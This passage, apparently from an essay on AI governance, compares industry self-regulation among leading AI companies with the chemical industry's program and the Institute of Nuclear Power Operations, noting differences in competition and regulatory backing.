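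The small number of leading AI companies may help. King and Lenox compare the chemical program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a self-regulatory body for US nuclear plants that has a much better reputation. The institute had fewer members, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to a government regulator, and it twice passed its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The leading AI companies are also few, but they compete far harder than the nuclear operators, and no US regulator has yet shut down one of their training runs.
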